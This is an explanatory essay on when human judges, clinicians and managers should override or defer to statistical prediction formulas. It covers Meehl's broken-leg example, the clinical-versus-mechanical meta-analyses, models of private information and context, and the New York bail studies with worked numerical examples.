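# Longer versus wider datasets: when people know things an algorithm does not, and when to defer to it anyway

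## Long records, wide observation and the decision to override

Many decisions about people rest on a prediction. A judge who sets bail has to estimate whether the defendant will come back for trial, and a loan officer has to estimate whether the applicant will repay. A statistical formula can make the same estimates from past records. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two ways of predicting in 1954, and researchers since then have repeatedly found that even simple formulas are more accurate, on average, than trained people. People still make most of these decisions. One argument for this is that someone who meets the defendant or applicant sees things that are missing from the formula's data. This argument is reasonable but does not always hold, and many studies now help to show when it does.

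It helps to picture the available information as a table in which each row is a case and each column is a fact. An invented table for bail decisions might look like this:

| Case | Age | Charge | Earlier missed court dates | Who came to court in support | Judge's decision | Came back for trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | Theft | 0 | (not recorded) | Release | Yes |
| 2 | 41 | Assault | 2 | (not recorded) | Detention | (unknown) |
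| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 400,000 | 35 | Theft | 1 | (not recorded) | Release | No |
| Today's | 27 | Theft | 1 | Mother and employer | ? | ? |

An algorithm can learn from hundreds of thousands of cases, far more than any judge hears in a career. But it can't learn from who came to court to support the defendant, because nobody recorded it. A judge remembers far fewer cases but can see that the defendant's mother and employer are in the courtroom. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, call the algorithm's dataset "longer" because it has more rows, or cases, and the human's "wider" because it has more columns, or facts about each case.

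Recorded information is the facts the algorithm receives, which the judge can usually read too. Private information is whatever the judge observes that the algorithm does not receive. It is private in this sense even if everyone in the courtroom can see it, as with the mother's presence.

Most of the algorithms that researchers have compared with human judgement are scoring models with a fixed list of inputs. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that covered American jurisdictions with over 66 million residents when Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote, takes its weights from a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a few facts into a probability. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, the test case in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), rates patients with bleeding in the gut from nine characteristics, including pulse and haemoglobin. Other models take a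 medical image as input. None of these is a general-purpose model like those widely used in 2026, which can take in pages of free text or a recorded conversation. It is easy to tell what information a scoring model lacks, because its inputs are listed.

### The override problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that a person with a wider dataset may have the advantage in at least some cases, even over an algorithm that is more accurate on average. They therefore object to the assumption that people should follow such an algorithm as often as possible. They see this assumption in the term "algorithm aversion", which behavioural scientists use for people's reluctance to follow a prediction tool, and in evaluations that count each departure from the tool as a failure. They call the task of working out when to follow the prediction the override problem. To override is to decide against the algorithm's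 recommendation, and to defer is to act on its output even where one's own judgement differs.

They describe two pure scenarios in which a judge disagrees with a bail algorithm. In one, the judge's extra information reveals something real, and the algorithm would have made the same prediction as the judge if that information had been among its inputs. In the other, the judge draws the wrong inference from the extra information. The algorithm is right even with its limited information, and adding the missing fact to its inputs would not resolve the disagreement. For example, the judge might take a defendant's sullen look as a sign of flight risk when sullen defendants return to court as often as cheerful ones.

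These two situations feel the same to the judge. In both, the judge knows a fact that the algorithm lacks and has a reason to depart from its output, so pointing to the fact cannot show that the override was a good one. To tell the situations apart, someone would have to give the algorithm data on the missing variable and see whether its prediction changes. This is usually impossible because nobody recorded those data.

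Judges probably misread a fair amount of what they see in court. To learn how well a mother's presence predicts the outcome, a judge would need records of many cases showing whether the mother was there and what the outcome was, and memory is a poor substitute for such records. Human judgement also contains noise, or variation unrelated to the outcome. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite work by Eren and Mocan, who found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. They also cite an older study in which Gottfredson had judges in Essex County, New Jersey, write down how likely 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those predictions and what the defendants did was about 0.2.

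### Three questions

Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the person has private information that bears on the outcome, whether the person uses it well, and who should then decide.

Alur and colleagues test whether a person has information an algorithm lacks by asking whether the person's prediction still helps predict the outcome once all the recorded facts are known. If a doctor can tell which of two patients with identical records will deteriorate, the doctor must be drawing on something outside the record. In a later paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) argue that a manager deciding how far to automate should ask whether human input improves the best algorithm the organisation could feasibly run. Whether people beat that algorithm on average is often irrelevant to that decision. They also caution that an expert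 who improves on a simple score may hold private information, or may just be combining the recorded facts in a way the score cannot. Only comparing patients with identical records can separate the two explanations.

People can have useful information and still use it, or the algorithm's output, badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of showing someone a prediction into what it would add if the person combined it perfectly with what they already know, and a penalty, subtracted from that, for combining it badly. The paper studies correlation neglect, which is treating the algorithm's output as independent evidence when the person and the algorithm have both used the same facts. For example, a doctor reads a worrying blood test and raises the estimated risk, then sees a high score and raises it again, although the score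 is high because of that same blood test.

In their model, the harm from double-counting depends on the overlap, which is the share of the algorithm's information that is redundant given what the person knows. With little overlap, even someone who double-counts gains from the prediction. With moderate overlap, a weak algorithm makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold the algorithm until it improves. With high overlap, an assisted person is never the best choice, so the person should decide alone until the algorithm is good enough to decide alone. The model assumes that people double-count, so it doesn't show how often they really do. But both the person and the algorithm can see most recorded information, so some overlap is normal.

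Who should decide depends on motives as well as accuracy. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a principal who can either act on an algorithm's prediction or delegate the decision to an agent who has private information and perhaps different aims. Delegating is best exactly when the principal would make the same choice as the agent after seeing the agent's information. Xu shows that when their aims diverge, requiring a human in the loop can produce worse decisions than a system with no human. So a person could have private information and interpret it correctly, but still be the wrong one to decide because their aims differ from the principal's.

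### A worked example

Alur and colleagues use a small model to show why comparing accuracy cannot settle whether a person has something to add. A simplified version needs only a little arithmetic. Let the outcome be

Y = X + U + chance,

where X stands for the recorded information, U for the private information, and chance for whatever nobody could know at the time. The three are independent of each other and average zero. The algorithm receives only X and, after enough past cases, predicts X. The person sees X and U but adds noise N, so the person's prediction is X + U + N.

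Suppose U has a variance of 1 and N has a variance of 2, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Chance adds the same amount to everyone's squared error, so we can leave it out and compare only the error that better information or steadier judgement could avoid. This avoidable error is 1 for the algorithm, which misses by U, and 2 for the person, who misses by N. The person's is twice as large, so an organisation that chose between them on this comparison alone would drop the person.

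Averaging the two predictions gives X + U/2 + N/2, which misses half of U and includes half of N. Its avoidable error is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 0.75. The best weighting puts two thirds on the algorithm and one third on the person, for an error of 4/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 2, or about 0.67. This is an example of complementarity, in which a person and an algorithm together do better than either would alone. A person who predicts worse than the algorithm can still hold information worth using. But because the person's prediction is noisy, using it removes only a third of the algorithm's avoidable error of 1, while a clean record of U would remove all of it.

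A judge who overrides the algorithm, however, replaces its prediction outright instead of averaging it with their own. In this example that is a mistake however far apart the two predictions are. If U and N both follow bell curves and the person's prediction exceeds the algorithm's, on average only a third of the gap is U and the rest is noise. The best prediction is therefore a third of the way from the algorithm's to the person's, which is closer to the algorithm's. If the only choices are to defer or to override, the person should defer every time, despite knowing something useful. The exception is a person who can tell when an observation is clear, as with the freshly broken leg in Meehl's well-known illustration, where there is almost no noise.

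The example so far has a person who reads U correctly, if shakily. Changing what the person does with U while keeping the noise the same gives the following avoidable errors, against 1 for the algorithm alone in every row:

| What the person does with U | Person alone | Plain average | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it correctly | 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ignores it | 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 (no weight on the person) |
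| Reads it backwards | 6 | 2.75 | 0.67 (negative weight on the person) |

A judge who reads U backwards is an extreme version of Ludwig and Mullainathan's judge who draws the wrong inference. An analyst with many of this judge's predictions could in principle exploit them by adjusting in the opposite direction, so a statistical test would correctly detect that they contain information beyond the record. Letting the judge override the algorithm would still make decisions much worse, because the test can show that a judge has private information without showing that the judge uses it correctly.

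The rows differ in how strongly the person's avoidable errors correlate with the algorithm's. The correlation is zero when the person reads U correctly, 0.58 when the person ignores it and 0.82 when the person reads it backwards. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) identify this correlation as a key factor in whether a decision-maker can extract value from a prediction, and show that some strategies guarantee an improvement when the errors are negatively correlated. Improvement is less certain when the correlation is zero. The plain average in the top row beats the algorithm only because the noise has a variance below 3, and an organisation may not know how noisy its own people's judgements are.

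### What more cases can and cannot fix

The worked example gave the algorithm unlimited past cases. With a finite number it has to estimate how X relates to the outcome, and it will be slightly off. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a standard decomposition to keep the two kinds of shortfall apart:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

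Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose records are identical. Learning error is the average squared gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true mean outcome for such people. More rows reduce learning error but do not change irreducible error.

In the example, suppose that chance also has a variance of 1 and that the algorithm has a single weight to estimate. Its learning error is then roughly 2 divided by the number of cases: 0.02 with a hundred cases and 0.0002 with ten thousand. The missing column adds 1 to the error either way, and would still add 1 with ten million cases.

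Lundberg and colleagues wanted to know what makes up the irreducible error in predictions about people's lives. They started from a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict, among other things, the school grades of American 15-year-olds. The entrants had 12,942 survey variables from birth to age nine, and the grades of 2,121 children to train on. The best entry reached an R² of 0.19, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The team then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done far better or worse than the best entry predicted.

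Some of what they found was already visible when the children were nine, but the survey had not recorded it. A girl they call Lola had a mother involved in dangerous illegal activity, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address in a better school district. Her grade average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. A social worker who knew the family might have expected her to do that well. In other cases, no one could have predicted the outcome. Bella's father died after the last of the childhood surveys, and her schooling fell apart. In the terms of the worked example, Lola's neighbour belongs to U and the death of Bella's father to chance. Irreducible error includes both, so a large irreducible error does not show that a well-placed human would have predicted better. The interviews also did not produce a short list of extra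 questions that would have fixed the predictions, because most of the missing facts were peculiar to one family.

Each extra column also multiplies the number of distinct kinds of case, so learning error can rise unless the number of rows grows enough. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a linear model using 1,000 variables, singly and in pairs, has 500,500 weights to estimate. A person who observes many details of each case but has only a modest number of cases to learn from should face the same difficulty.

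A Dutch contest came close to directly testing long data against wide data. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147 researchers who tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The long dataset was the national register, with about 4 million people to train on and decades of information about income, household and family. The wide dataset was a survey with only 987 known outcomes for training, which also asked people about their health, values, relationship quality and whether they intended to have a child. Scores use the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual parents a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

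The best register model had an F1 score of 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. This gap overstates the survey model's advantage, because births were more common in the survey sample and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After the team matched the birth rates, the survey model scored 0.63, with a margin of error that includes 0.59. When they ran both models on the same people, the register model had the larger squared error. A cautious conclusion is that fewer than a thousand survey records with the right variables were at least as useful for prediction as 4 million register records without them.

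The register's length did help. When its data was cut to the size of the survey, the register model's score fell to 0.50. But the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. Most of the survey's strength came from questions about whether and when people meant to have children. A formula using only these stated intentions scored 0.64, and performance dropped substantially when the team retrained two of the survey models without them. A large language model fine-tuned on the register data scored 0.57, just below the winning conventional model, so a more elaborate algorithm did not make up for the missing answers. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the cases where both were available, so each source contained information the other lacked. The private information in this contest was people's knowledge of their own plans, which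 is about as good as private information gets, and better than a judge's impression of a stranger.

An extra variable, on average, helps prediction much less than a question about intentions does. In *Economies of scope in data aggregation*, Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2023) added variables step by step to a health dataset and found that 1 percent more predictors improved accuracy by 0.087 to 0.132 percent. The case for human judgement therefore depends heavily on which variables the person can see, and a long list of unrecorded impressions may add very little.

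### Selective labels and omitted payoffs

Two features of the data make it hard to tell whether a person who overrode an algorithm was right. One is the selective labels problem, where outcomes exist only for cases that past decision-makers treated in a certain way. In the invented bail table, the last column is blank for the detained defendant because someone in jail cannot miss a court date.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans and could check only some of its loan officers' disagreements with an algorithm. When officers approved an applicant the algorithm would have refused, the company could see whether the borrower repaid. When they refused an applicant the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment to observe. Using the repayment records of similar-looking borrowers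 instead may mislead, because the officers may have refused those applicants over something they noticed but never wrote down. The private information whose value is in dispute can therefore also distort the measurement. Researchers have partial remedies, such as comparing strict and lenient judges who are assigned cases more or less at random.

The other difficulty is that an algorithm predicts one outcome, while the person deciding may properly care about others too. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the resulting distortion omitted payoff bias, and illustrate it by comparing bail with sentencing. A bail decision is meant to depend on whether the defendant will flee or endanger the public, so a prediction of those risks covers most of what the judge needs. A sentencing judge also weighs culpability, remorse and what the offence deserves. If that judge gives a short sentence to a remorseful offender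 whom an algorithm rates as likely to reoffend, and the offender does reoffend, the override counts as an error on the algorithm's measure. But the judge may have estimated the risk correctly and chosen the shorter sentence because of the offender's remorse.

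## The broken leg: the classic case for departing from a formula

The best-known example of a justified override comes from Meehl himself. In his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, and an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg. He gave a fuller version in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist's equation, based on age, academic subject and introversion, gives Professor X a 90 percent chance of seeing a film tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has broken a leg. Any sensible sociologist would predict that the professor will stay at home.

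### Why a broken leg is a good reason

Meehl asked why the equation had no term for broken legs. The sociologist had built and checked it on 750 people, none of whom had a broken leg. A wider dataset with a column for broken legs would not have helped, because all 750 entries would have been identical. A much longer dataset would have included a few broken legs, but a great many other rare events can also keep someone at home.

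The doctor does not need past cases of professors with broken legs. As Meehl pointed out, a broken leg is one of many injuries that stop people moving about, and going to the cinema is one of many activities that require moving about. Everyone has plenty of experience of how such injuries affect such activities. The doctor's advantage therefore comes partly from knowing a fact about the professor and partly from general knowledge that makes the fact easy to interpret.

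The fact also has to be strong enough to outweigh the formula. A 90 percent chance means odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the formula makes sense only when the new fact brings those odds below even. Among people to whom the formula gives the same chance, the fact must therefore be more than nine times as common in those who stay at home as in those who go. A freshly broken leg easily meets this threshold. But suppose the doctor had reported only that the professor looked tired, and that tiredness is twice as common among those who stay at home. The odds would fall to 9 to 2, which is still an 82 percent chance of going. The doctor would have information that the formula lacks and would be right that it makes going less likely, but overriding the formula would still be a mistake.

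Broken legs are rare, which limits how much an observer can gain by spotting them. Suppose the formula predicts that each of 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 900 do. Ten of the 100 who stay at home have broken legs. An observer who overrides the formula for only those ten cuts its errors from 100 to 90. If the observer also overrides it for 50 other people, based on impressions that have nothing to do with the outcome, about 45 of those overrides will be wrong and 5 will be right. The total rises to about 130 errors, so the observer does worse than the formula despite spotting every broken leg. About a dozen overrides based on irrelevant impressions are enough to cancel the gain from the ten good ones.

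### Seeing too many broken legs

Meehl thought that clinicians make this mistake often. In 1957 he advised them to go against the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 review in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that a clinician who noticed rare, decisive facts could in principle beat a formula. They noted that this is easy to test by giving clinicians the formula's conclusion along with the case data and letting them depart from it when they like. The few studies that had done this all found that the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had followed the formula every time, because they introduced more errors than they corrected. The review left open whether clinicians could beat the formula by overriding it less often.

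One study they described, by Leli and Filskov, tested how well progressive brain dysfunction could be diagnosed from intelligence tests. A statistical rule classified 83 percent of new cases correctly. With the same test results, inexperienced clinicians classified 63 percent correctly and experienced ones 58 percent. When clinicians also saw the rule's conclusions, the inexperienced group rose to 68 percent and the experienced group to 75 percent, still below the rule. This is good evidence that people depart from a formula too often, but weaker evidence about broken legs, because the clinicians had no information beyond the test results the rule used.

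Extra facts may encourage unnecessary overrides by making people more confident without making them more accurate. Collins, in *Additional information*, describes an experiment in which horse-racing handicappers predicted the winners of ten-horse races. With five pieces of information, they expected to get 19 percent right and did about that well. With ten, they expected 24 percent and got 17. With forty, they expected more than 30 percent and still got 17. Collins also cites a 1965 study in which Oskamp gave psychologists more and more information about a clinical case. Their accuracy soon stopped improving, but their confidence kept rising.

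### What the clinical studies found

In 1986 Meehl remarked, in a line that Alur and colleagues quote, that no controversy in social science had so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction". *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the standard meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of those studies. It compiled 136 comparisons of predictions by people and by formulas about health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, the paper's term for any fixed rule or formula, was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equal.

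In many of these studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, so the collection also bears on wider datasets. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl thought that a mixture of chance and the clinicians' extra data probably explained the eight studies in which clinicians clearly did better. But across the whole collection, they found no overall effect of having more data than the formula. Grove and colleagues reported that clinicians even did worse relative to the formula when the data included a clinical interview, which should reveal things a file omits.

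These results are strong evidence against the idea that seeing more makes a person more accurate than a formula. They are weaker evidence about whether any of the extra information was useful, because an average over many studies can obscure a few broken legs among many impressions that predicted nothing. The studies also compared clinicians with formulas, and a person who is less accurate than a formula can still improve its prediction, as the earlier example with variances showed. Testing whether clinicians do this requires a study that combines their judgment with the formula.

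### When managers' knowledge helped

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, carried out such a study in five business forecasting situations. Some of the forecasters were buyers for fashion catalogues who predicted demand for the clothes. Blattberg and Hoch built simple statistical models from company databases and developed a way to isolate the managers' intuition, meaning what their forecasts contained beyond the model. In every situation, a combination of manager and model predicted better than either alone. On average, the combination's R² was 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two. Blattberg and Hoch reported this as a 16 percent improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65.

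They suggested giving half the weight to the model's prediction and half to the manager's. Equal weights are rarely the best, but a company can use them without first collecting the records needed to estimate better ones. The manager also never has to decide which cases are exceptions, as someone who overrides a model does.

The method of combining forecasts matters even when people have no inside knowledge. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* reports a laboratory study of 68 monthly data series from a forecasting competition. Combined forecasts were more accurate than single ones, and a plain average worked far better than letting people blend the forecasts by judgement. The participants are unlikely to have had inside knowledge of the series, so some of the benefit of averaging must come from errors cancelling out. Part of the gain in Blattberg and Hoch's study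 may have the same cause.

Economic forecasting offers a more direct comparison, because forecasters often run a model and then adjust its output by hand. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), a Boston Federal Reserve article, compared adjusted forecasts with the ones the same models produced mechanically. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions. Because each pair of forecasts came from the same model, the model's quality cannot explain the difference. *Interaction of Judgemental and Statistical Forecasting Methods*, a review from the same period, also concluded that well-informed experts forecast better than many researchers had claimed.

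Managers and economists added something when so many clinicians did not. Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, proposed that the result depends on how much contextual information there is and whether the person and the model share it equally. If a psychologist and a formula both work from the same test scores, the psychologist can contribute only a different way of combining them, and formulas are good at combining. A buyer who has handled the dresses and followed the fashions may know things that are not in last year's sales figures. On this view, the findings on clinicians are compatible with those on managers and economists. Yaniv and Hogarth also recommended combining judgmental and statistical predictions.

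Their explanation is incomplete, because people in the clinical studies with interviews had more information than the formula and it did not help. People seem to need information the formula lacks to add anything beyond making averages steadier, but having it is not enough. Managers may also have had better opportunities to learn than clinicians, since a buyer soon finds out how many dresses were sold, while a clinician may never hear what happened to a patient.

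### Choosing the right facts for each person

Defenders of human judgement often say that a person can adapt to the individual. A doctor who learns that a patient is fasting can reinterpret the patient's dizziness, while an algorithm with no input for fasting cannot. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) built a mathematical model to find out how much this flexibility is worth. They use "context" to mean facts selected to suit the individual. Context differs from private information because an algorithm's designers could have made any of these facts an input.

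In the model, each person is described by a list of *n* yes-or-no facts, and a function of the complete list determines the outcome, such as the severity of an illness. The algorithm and the human both see a few standard facts, like laboratory results. The algorithm also sees a large share of the other facts, the same ones for every patient. The human sees a smaller share but can choose different facts for different patients, perhaps asking one about sleep and another about money. Each then estimates the outcome, without any error of inference, by averaging over everyone who matches the patient on the facts observed.

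Iakovlev and Liang further favor the human by assuming that the conversation always reveals the facts that serve the patient best. They define the value of context as the patient's payoff when the evaluator sees those facts minus the payoff when the evaluator sees only the standard ones.

This value can be large. Suppose there are 100 facts about a patient, and the outcome is good if the answers to the first two are the same and equally bad if they differ. An evaluator who sees only the first has to guess the midpoint. A patient whose answers match can move that guess to "good" by mentioning the second fact. The other 98 make no difference. But patients can count on this only if they know how the facts determine the outcome, and they usually don't.

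The main theorem therefore assumes that the patient has no idea beforehand which of the nonstandard facts matter or in which direction. It also assumes that the patient believes adding facts to the list lets the outcome depend on them in more complicated ways without making it more predictable overall. Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows.

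To see why, suppose a coin toss gives each possible combination of facts an outcome of +1 or −1, and the patient wants the highest possible estimate. With no standard facts and only two others, there are four combinations. An evaluator who learns one fact averages over the two combinations that fit it, and one who learns nothing averages over all four. A patient who could always reveal whichever fact helped most, or neither, would gain 0.31 on average.

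Adding facts gives the patient more sets of facts to choose from, which raises the best estimate available. But it also makes each estimate an average over more combinations, and averages of many coin tosses lie close to zero. The table gives the results when the human can learn up to half the facts. Its last column gives an upper limit on the average gain, calculated from a standard formula for the largest of many random quantities.

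| Facts in all | Sets of facts the patient could reveal | Combinations behind each estimate when half are known | Average gain is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 638 | 32 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 616,666 | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| 40 | about 619 billion | 1,048,576 | 0.007 |

The number of choices grows enormously, but it affects the limit only through the square root of its logarithm. The typical distance of each estimate from zero halves with every four facts added, so even someone who can pick the best of 619 billion sets gains almost nothing. In this world the meaning of each fact depends on all the others, so knowing some of them helps very little while many are still unknown.

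Iakovlev and Liang extend the theorem in two ways. The expected gain also shrinks to zero for whichever patient in the population benefits most, which matters to a hospital that fears a lawsuit over a single case. The result also holds if patients choose what to disclose and doctors draw conclusions from that choice.

### When to prefer the human evaluator

Since selecting facts adds so little, the comparison between the human and the algorithm depends on how many facts each sees. A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis should therefore prefer the algorithm once there are enough facts, even if the human always asks the best possible questions. Iakovlev and Liang show that 14 facts are enough if the human sees 10 percent of them and the algorithm sees 90 percent, under a mild condition on how the patient's payoff varies with the evaluation.

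With 14 facts, 10 percent rounds down to one and 90 percent to twelve. In the coin-tossing version, the human's estimate is an average over 8,192 combinations and the algorithm's is an average over four, so it is not surprising that one well-chosen fact loses to twelve arbitrary ones. The example is better for showing that the theorem does not need millions of variables than for representing a medical consultation, where a doctor usually learns more than one thing.

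The conclusion reverses for people who do not want accuracy. Suppose an employer pays each worker a wage equal to the evaluation, and a worker dislikes risk. The average wage is the same whoever does the evaluating. But more information spreads the evaluations out, so the algorithm gives some workers much more than the average and others much less, while a human who sees few facts keeps wages closer to the average. The worker should therefore prefer the human, even one who asks the least favourable questions. The algorithm is better when the payoff is a convex function of the evaluation, so that a spread of evaluations is worth more than their average, and the human is better when it is concave. A preference for human evaluation is therefore no sign that the human knows more, since the worker in this example prefers the human because the human knows less.

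### Where the theorem stops applying

The assumption that the patient knows nothing about the nonstandard facts is very strong. It fails even if the patient knows only that exactly one of them determines the outcome, but not which one. In practice, people know a good deal about which facts are likely to matter, and Iakovlev and Liang examine two ways this knowledge can restore the value of context.

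Context may be worth a lot when only a few facts are relevant, such as when ten facts settle whether someone will be good at a job and an applicant can mention all ten in an interview. If there are too many relevant facts to mention, the value of context vanishes. A problem can move between these groups as knowledge improves. For example, an algorithm may diagnose a disease from thousands of details in a scan that nobody can interpret. Researchers may later find that a handful of describable features contain the same information, and a patient could then convey those features in a conversation.

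The other is that people know the effect of a particular fact in advance. Iakovlev and Liang's example is a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and now sees a doctor about a possible thyroid condition. The patient knows that this history raises the risk, so the value of mentioning it does not shrink as the number of other facts grows. Once the doctor has taken it into account, though, searching through the patient's remaining facts should add little on average.

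A broken leg is a fact of this kind. It keeps nearly everyone at home, so nobody needs to know how it interacts with hundreds of other facts about the professor. The theorem therefore gives some support to Meehl's advice. It is reasonable to depart from a formula over an unusual fact whose effect one already understands, and much less reasonable to expect that some unusual fact about each person will matter. A designer could add living near Chernobyl to a thyroid algorithm's inputs, but it is impractical to add every rare event that people would recognise as decisive. This is why Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that formulas will always miss some.

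In the model, the human also has perfect judgement, which is generous given the clinical studies. But Iakovlev and Liang acknowledge that the model leaves out information only the human can get. The human and the algorithm draw on the same pool of facts, and the human's only advantage is being able to choose among them. In the earlier bail example, the mother's presence in the courtroom lies outside that pool, and the theorem places no limit on how much such a fact could be worth.

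## New York bail: whether what judges see in court helps them predict

Bail is a good setting for estimating how much facts like the mother's presence help judges predict, because courts make the decision very often and record whether each released defendant comes back. In the United States, an arrested person must appear before a judge within 24 to 48 hours, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as a location monitor, demand cash as security, or refuse release. About 200 judges in New York City make these decisions, which the news report *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* calls "snap determinations". The New York studies reduce the options to two, release or detention before trial.

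The records include the defendant's age, the number and severity of the current charges, and any past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The judge also sees how the defendant looks and behaves, and who has come to court in support. The lawyers may mention a new job or a sick child. Some of what the judge hears therefore depends on the defence lawyer, and Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the quality of legal representation varies enormously.

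### Starting from the lenient judges

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, including Ludwig and Mullainathan, published the best-known comparison of bail judges with an algorithm. They used New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision about release. The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released, because judges in New York were legally supposed to consider only that risk. It learned from the records of released defendants, without using their race or sex.

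Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then missed court. The judges had seen these defendants in person, so they had not used what they saw to pick out the reliable ones very well. But the defendants they detained, whose outcomes are unknown, might have missed court even more often if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this selective labels problem by comparing judges who differed in leniency. Within each courtroom and shift, New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges face similar defendants. Yet the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

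To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose lenient judges release 850 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of those released miss court. Stricter judges, facing 1,000 similar defendants, release 750, and 125 miss court. By detaining 100 more people, the stricter judges have prevented 25 missed appearances. The researchers then take the 850 people the lenient judges released, pick the 100 with the highest predicted risk, and count how many missed court, to see what the algorithm would have achieved with the same 100 extra detentions. If 45 missed court, the algorithm would have prevented 20 more missed appearances than the stricter judges did.

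This comparison needs no guesses about outcomes, because the algorithm picks only from defendants whom the lenient judges released. It can also show whether private information helps judges predict. If stricter judges could spot unreliable defendants whose files looked good, their extra detentions might prevent more missed appearances than the algorithm's. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm's prevented more. The stricter judges drew their extra detentions from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants.

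The method can only add detentions to those the lenient judges ordered. To estimate the gain from letting the algorithm rank everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues ran a simulation, which also had to assume how detained defendants would have behaved. In the simulation, following the algorithm reduced missed appearances by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed appearances. Judges detained about 260 of every 1,000 defendants, so a 41.9 percent reduction would mean roughly 110 fewer people in jail. The study uses "crime" as shorthand for missed appearances, so the 24.7 percent figure can be mistaken for a fall in offending.

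### A model of the judges that beat the judges

Judges might do worse than the algorithm because they weigh the recorded facts badly, or because things outside the file that have little to do with whether a defendant returns to court sway them. To examine the second possibility, Kleinberg and colleagues built a "predicted judge", a model that uses the recorded facts to predict whether judges would detain a defendant. The model is trained only on judges' decisions, without data on who missed court. It then selects as many people for detention as the judges did, starting with those it predicts judges would be most likely to detain.

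The predicted judge did better than the real ones. It copies any mistakes that judges usually make in weighing the file, so a better grasp of risk cannot explain its success. Unlike a real judge, it leaves out everything that makes one decision depart from the usual decision for that file, including useful private information, misread impressions and the judge's mood. Leaving all of this out improved the decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that, on net, it was noise.

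That conclusion is easy to overstate. In the worked example at the start, the judge's prediction was X + U + N, where X is the recorded information, U is the private information and N is noise. A model of that judge would predict X alone. In the table, the variance of N stays at 2 while the amount of useful private information changes.

| Variance of U | Avoidable error of the predicted judge | Avoidable error of the judge | Best weighting of the two |
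|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.20 |

The predicted judge does better than the actual judge in the first two rows. In the first, the judge sees nothing useful. In the second, the judge has real information and reads it correctly, but the noise outweighs it. The New York result is evidence against the third row for the average judge, but it does not show which of the first two is correct. It is therefore a good reason not to let the average judge override an algorithm freely, but a much weaker reason to think that nothing in the courtroom is worth recording.

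An average can also hide a few judges who read defendants well. And if the model learns from many judges, it averages out disagreements between them as well as each judge's own inconsistency. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention one such disagreement, in which some judges are relatively harsh on one type of case and others on another. Part of the predicted judge's advantage may come from averaging out such differences.

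A single judge may also be inconsistent. Besides the football results, Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study by Heyes and Saberian in which a 10-degree rise in outdoor temperature made immigration judges 7 percent less likely to rule for an applicant. The weather may affect bail judges too, although it carries no information about the defendant.

### Mistakes that private information cannot excuse

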